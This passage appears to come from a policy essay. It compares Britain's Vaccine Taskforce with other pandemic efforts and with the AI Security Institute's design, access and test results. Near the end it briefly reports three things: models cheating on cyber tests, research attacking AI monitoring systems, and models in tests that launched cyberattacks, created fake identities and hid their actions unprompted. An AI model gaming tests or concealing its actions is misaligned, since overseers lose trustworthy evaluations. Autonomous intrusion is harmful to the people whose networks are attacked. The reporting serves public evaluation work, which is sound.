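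Much of what the Vaccine Taskforce relied on was in place before Bingham arrived. Scientists had first conceived many of the messenger RNA vaccines as cancer treatments. Researchers understood this kind of virus from earlier, failed attempts to make vaccines against two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Oxford vaccine would not have existed without public research funding. She also said that British biotechnology manufacturers had begun preparing to make vaccines in February 2020, before the government asked them to.

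The regulator's speed also helps to explain why Britain started vaccinating first. Britain needed both doses from Pfizer and the regulator's approval of the vaccine, and it had both by early December 2020. The taskforce was responsible for the contract that supplied the doses, but not for the approval.

Some of the conditions Bingham had set were also slow to take effect. In July 2020 she wrote to Cat Little, a senior Treasury official, "We have not received any money even for day-to-day working." She added that she had told Johnson the government itself was the biggest risk to the taskforce. Her team had to write about 30 business cases, each with separate strategic, economic, commercial, financial and management sections but no section on the science. She acknowledged only one quick decision, a binding preliminary agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech.

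So the taskforce chose most of its vaccines before it had the dedicated budget and quick approvals it is now famous for. But that summer it already had a team of industry experts and a Prime Minister who wanted it to succeed. This suggests that expertise and political backing mattered more than the special spending rules, although the rules might have arrived even later if Bingham had not complained.

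The taskforce's results also varied from one goal to another. When counsel asked Bingham to judge her work, she said she had succeeded in securing vaccines for Britain but claimed only modest success in preparing for future pandemics. On sharing vaccines with the world, she said Britain had promised money but acted late, and was not among the top ten countries donating vaccines in 2021. The taskforce did best where it could finish the job by recommending a contract for ministers to approve, and worse where it needed other people to carry on the work by giving away doses or keeping factories open.

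### Treatments for people who were already ill

The government also had a Therapeutics Taskforce for COVID-19 treatments, which is a useful comparison. It sat in the health department, and a career civil servant led it for much of its life. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the official said they had joined the civil service in 2000 and worked on Britain's exit from the European Union just before the pandemic. A scheme that moved volunteers to urgent work gave them a three-month post as a deputy director in April 2020, and they were promoted to director in July.

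Counsel for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group representing people at high risk from COVID-19, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the treatments programme was "the poor relation" of the vaccine programme, and that it was slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results. He was arguing on the group's behalf, and Hallett did not repeat that judgement in her statement. She praised the temporary taskforces for their work on treatments as well as vaccines.

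But several witnesses supported parts of his argument. Dix thought the government had shown less enthusiasm for treatments than for vaccines. Sajid Javid, who became Health Secretary in June 2021, said vaccines had an "almost unlimited budget" while antivirals, drugs that stop a virus from multiplying, had no overall budget. He had to ask the Treasury to approve each purchase, and its officials questioned the clinical case for the drugs.

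Antivirals had their own taskforce by then. Johnson announced it in April 2021, and it merged with the Therapeutics Taskforce a year later, according to a health department statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its chair, Eddie Gray, was frustrated that funding took so long and that the Treasury approved far less than he had recommended. One of its members, Ruth McKernan, was a partner in Bingham's firm. The Antivirals Taskforce therefore had a chair and a member with the right contacts, but not the money or priority that vaccines had. It did eventually secure two oral antivirals.

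The difference in design may not explain the difference in results. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the inquiry that the science of antivirals was much weaker than that of vaccines. The early trials of treatments were also disorganised, and many were too small to give a clear answer. An outside chair with direct access to Johnson might have organised the trials better, but could not have made the drugs work.

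The most successful treatment did not depend on having a chair like Bingham. Researchers had already set up a national trial called RECOVERY when she took over, and she left it alone because she thought they were running it "beautifully". The trial found that dexamethasone, an existing anti-inflammatory drug, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. This success required a good trial and a health service able to recruit patients. It did not require a team of buyers, because officials did not have to choose among unproven products or persuade a company to build a factory.

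### The antibodies the taskforce did not deliver

The Vaccine Taskforce also failed in part of its own remit. It had kept responsibility for antibodies for people whom vaccines could not protect, but Bingham told counsel that she had not succeeded in securing them.

The dispute was mainly about Evusheld, a long-acting antibody designed to protect people for six months or more. Britain never bought it for the health service. Bingham told the inquiry that from late October 2020 she felt the government was neglecting this kind of protection. In August 2021, after she had left, the acting director of the Antivirals Taskforce wrote that there was "limited enthusiasm" for it across government. Dix said the official reasons for not buying Evusheld were "excuses" and that the real reason was cost.

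Another witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry defended the decision. The regulator did not authorise Evusheld until 17 March 2022, later than officials had expected, and by then vaccines were protecting many people with weak immune systems. Vaccines also lost much less effectiveness than antibodies as the virus changed. Counsel for the families replied that this did not help people who could not respond to a vaccine at all, and Whitty accepted that Evusheld would have had "at least some niche use".

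Whichever side was right, the taskforce's design did not determine the outcome. Bingham's team could recommend a product and negotiate for it, but could not make ministers buy it. Bingham also left in December 2020, long before the regulator decided whether the drug worked, and a chair who stayed for two years might have pressed the case harder.

### Protective equipment

Government buyers of masks, gowns and gloves also worked outside the normal rules in 2020, with much worse results. They bought about £15 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026).

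The buyers also set up a High Priority Lane, a fast track that tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government. The inquiry called it a "misguided attempt at prioritisation" and blamed poor preparation rather than bad intentions, but said no government should use one again.

The Vaccine Taskforce relied on connections too. Johnson appointed Bingham without a competition, and Dix was one of her contacts. Personal contacts did less harm in the taskforce than in equipment buying because the taskforce used them to find experts, who then examined the products. A company that knew Bingham still had to show Dix's team its trial data and manufacturing plans. The equipment buyers had too few people who understood the products, and they could not easily see what was in stock or how fast hospitals were using it.

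The equipment buyers also had a harder job in some ways. They faced a flood of offers and hospitals that needed supplies immediately, while the vaccine team could choose from a known list of candidates. Relaxing the rules let both groups act faster, but only the vaccine team had the knowledge to make good decisions.

### What five cases can show

The comparisons so far cover five efforts, all from the same pandemic.

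| Effort | How the government organised it | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Outside chair with a line to the Prime Minister, industry experts | Large budget, approved late | Early supply of effective vaccines |
| Protective antibodies | The same taskforce | Budget for antibody work | No purchase of Evusheld |
| Antivirals | Taskforce linked to the health department, with its own chair | No overall budget | Two drugs that patients could take by mouth |
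| Dexamethasone | National trial run by researchers | Low-cost existing drug | About 22,000 British lives saved by March 2021 |
| Protective equipment | Emergency buying under relaxed rules, with too few specialists | About £15 billion | Almost £10 billion wasted |

Relaxed rules don't guarantee good results, since they failed with protective equipment. An outside chair with access to the Prime Minister doesn't guarantee them either, since the antibody work had one and still fell short. Nor is such a chair always necessary, because dexamethasone succeeded without one.

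Comparing the five efforts can't show how much each part of the design contributed to the vaccine programme. They differed in their science, urgency and number of suppliers as well as their organisation, and there are more differences than cases. The vaccine programme ran only once, with Bingham reporting to Johnson, so its results don't show what would have happened if she had reported to a director general.

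Luck makes the comparison even less reliable. If the taskforce had made the same decisions and every vaccine had failed, the government would have lost much of the money it paid upfront, and MPs might now cite the taskforce alongside the High Priority Lane. DSIT made a related point to the inquiry when it called the success "only part of the story" and asked for a clear analysis of the risks and of the work set aside for vaccines.

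### More taskforces, or a better civil service

Darren Jones, a senior minister in Starmer's government, drew a more confident lesson. In early 2026 he announced taskforces to tackle the government's most urgent problems, citing the Vaccine Taskforce and the recovery of the Passport Office as examples. The new teams could hire more flexibly, buy more quickly and skip some approvals, and each would have a direct line to Number 10. He had not yet decided which problems they would work on, and said ministers would be competing for a taskforce.

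Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government objected to that order of events in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, arguing that ministers should first find problems that suit a taskforce and then design a team for each. Of Jones's two examples, the Vaccine Taskforce took large risks and relied on outside experts, while Abi Tierney improved the Passport Office through "granular detail", repairing systems that had gone wrong. Keenan also pointed out that buying protective equipment had involved a high tolerance of risk outside the normal system.

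Her other worry was that special teams would replace reform. If only a special team can get things done, the ordinary system needs fixing, but ministers busy with special teams may not have time to fix it. Pat McFadden, Jones's predecessor, had promised a year earlier to make the state "more like a start up", and Jones was now saying much the same.

In the same speech, Jones also announced reforms to the whole civil service, including a national school to train officials, more senior staff with experience of running services, and fewer approvals, based on a trial at the tax authority. He argued that the government could improve the system and deal with urgent problems at the same time. Keenan accepted that both were possible and welcomed several of the reforms, but she doubted that ministers would give the slower work enough attention.

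The UK government has also started planning for taskforces in advance. It says its crisis manual, the Amber Book, has included principles for setting up and running them since April 2025. This answers part of the criticism of the government's response in 2020, when officials had to invent emergency systems as they went along. But the principles apply to long crises, not to the ordinary political priorities for which ministers also want taskforces.

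Burnham's government added three more taskforces in September 2026, on the cost of living, public control and community renewal. Louise Haigh would chair all three, and the government promised that they would "rewire the state". Keenan, in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, was more hopeful about these because no single department was responsible for their subjects, the Prime Minister cared about them, and Haigh was powerful enough to coordinate the departments involved.

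Keenan reported that many officials had "taskforce fatigue". A badly designed taskforce duplicates work already under way at the centre of government, and it can sideline departments that know the subject. She wanted small central teams that would borrow people already working on related issues and share some control with departments, councils and mayors. She wrote that taskforces had no fixed model or standard set of powers.

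Her advice helps to distinguish the two AI taskforces. The 2023 taskforce's job was to test frontier models. Like the vaccine programme, this needed rare expertise from outside government, and no other department was already doing it. The 2026 AI Taskforce has to get schools, hospitals and call centres to use AI, which is more like repairing the Passport Office. Someone has to find out how each service works and change it piece by piece, with the cooperation of the people who run it. Tierney may therefore be a better model for the 2026 taskforce than Bingham.

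One of the Institute's exceptions, class approvals, is now also open to other organisations. So a taskforce or institute can help reform the system if someone studies its special arrangements and passes on the useful ones. Keenan worried that nobody would have time to do this.

### What the AI body has delivered

The 2023 AI taskforce's quickest success was hiring a technical team, which it did within months. The first test results were not published until May 2024.

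Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who called the Institute "highly effective", report that it has since tested leading models before release and found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. They also say that AI safety organisations around the world have adopted its tools. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect. Their adoption of Inspect is better evidence of its quality than praise from British ministers, because they were free to choose something else.

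In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published several results within a few days. It had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, which can make the results misleading. Its researchers had also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models, to see whether the systems would catch bad behaviour. The Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading American models in cyber capability.

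Eastern Eye reported in August that models had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions in recent tests without being told to. It said companies were using the findings to strengthen their safeguards. It also recalled that critics in 2023 had expected the Institute to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work.

The Institute reported a still more serious result on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had tested two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it had built, and both broke in without human help in every run they completed. The network's designers had hardened it and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

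The test favoured the attackers. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. A model first beat the Institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, so the most capable models went from beating the easy test to beating the hardest one in under eight months.

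That pace is a good argument for a standing team that can act quickly. If officials had needed a year to hire specialists and approve a contract for a test network, they would have measured models that were already out of date. The Institute's hiring arrangements helped it recruit the people it needed to build a realistic network, but only OpenAI could give it permission to test the models without safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get.

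The number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how much safer the public is, and it depends partly on how hard the testers look. Judging what difference the Institute made would require knowing which problems the companies would have missed or ignored without it, and most of that evidence is confidential.

### Money, the summit and good timing

Other advantages might explain the AI body's success, most obviously money. The government announced £100 million for it before most countries had anything similar. This explanation partly overlaps with the design, because Bingham had made a dedicated budget one of her conditions. But a university or an ordinary government laboratory might also have built a strong team with that much money, and Britain did not try that.

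The Bletchley Park summit gave the taskforce a deadline. Hiring surged in the weeks before the summit and slowed sharply afterwards, although the chair and the rules stayed the same. This pattern fits well with the deadline having caused the rush, but doesn't prove it, because Hogarth said he had slowed down deliberately.

Timing also helped. In 2023, researchers worried about AI had few serious government teams to choose from, so a new one could attract people such as Irving. A country that set up an identical body in 2026 would have to compete with Britain's, as well as with AI companies and nonprofits.

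The design probably mattered most for recruitment. An ordinary DSIT directorate could have received the money and prepared for the summit, but it would have struggled to pay an engineer £145,000 or to hire one without an open competition. But the first recruits arrived before the class approvals, so Hogarth's contacts, part-time appointments and secondments are more likely explanations for the early hiring.

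### Seventeen days without access

The Institute's access to models had a clearer test in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to keep new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the Institute lost its access for 17 days.

The 17-day interruption happened even though the Institute had the same directors, researchers and budget as before and had recently moved closer to the Prime Minister. A request from Washington was enough to cause it because the Institute has no legal right to see a model. The December tests suggest that the Institute's cooperation with OpenAI, at least, survived.

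The episode came during a wider argument about whether the Institute was strong enough. Figueiredo (2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*) reported calls at a parliamentary event on 7 September for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the Institute. In October Narayan promised further safeguards, and Woollacott (2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) asked whether the pledges went far enough. Ten days later Taylor asked whether the Institute was "still fit for purpose", but credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China.

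Narayan's defence was that Britain already had valuable access to frontier models before their release. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that this access was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it. He would consider regulation to force testing if necessary, but thought public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave a more cautious answer in November. They thought the Institute could no longer take early access for granted and should rely on it less, especially as other public bodies and American nonprofits were doing similar work. It could help set standards for British companies that test AI, so that the government could buy from firms it trusted. It could also work with ARIA on ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. They thought the Institute could act as an honest broker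 because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

They acknowledged that developing the testing industry would go beyond the Institute's current remit and require a political decision. Taking on this work would also weaken the narrow focus Hogarth had chosen for the taskforce. The Institute can do more than his first team could, but it would have to set standards for an industry while continuing to test models that improve every few months.

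The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed the Institute's achievements to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The design has helped a lot with access to talent but little with cooperation. Whether the Institute is fit for purpose therefore depends on what it is meant to do. It has shown that it can tell ministers what a new model can do, provided it can get access to the model.

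### Institutes in other countries

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations, often with British help. These organisations should be a better test than the pandemic cases, because they do roughly the same job as Britain's.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a more conventional position within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a long-established agency of the Commerce Department. According to Narayan, it is the only other institute whose government sees frontier models before release. Early access therefore does not require an unusual design, at least in the country where most of the leading companies are based. The American government can also use existing provisions for testing AI under military rules.

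Britain got similar access without those advantages, which is some evidence for its design. Companies may have cooperated because the Institute had researchers they respected and could offer them useful tests. But Britain also started early, spent more than most and could draw on GCHQ's knowledge of cyberattacks, any of which might have been enough to win their cooperation. And Narayan, as the responsible minister, had reason to stress how special the arrangement was.

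France and Japan would be fairer comparisons than the United States because, like Britain, they can't easily compel American companies to cooperate. If their institutes had similar budgets but hired through ordinary civil service competitions, and ended up with fewer specialists and less access to models, the case for the British design would be much stronger. Testing this would require figures on their pay, hiring times and spending, and a record of which models each institute had access to before release.
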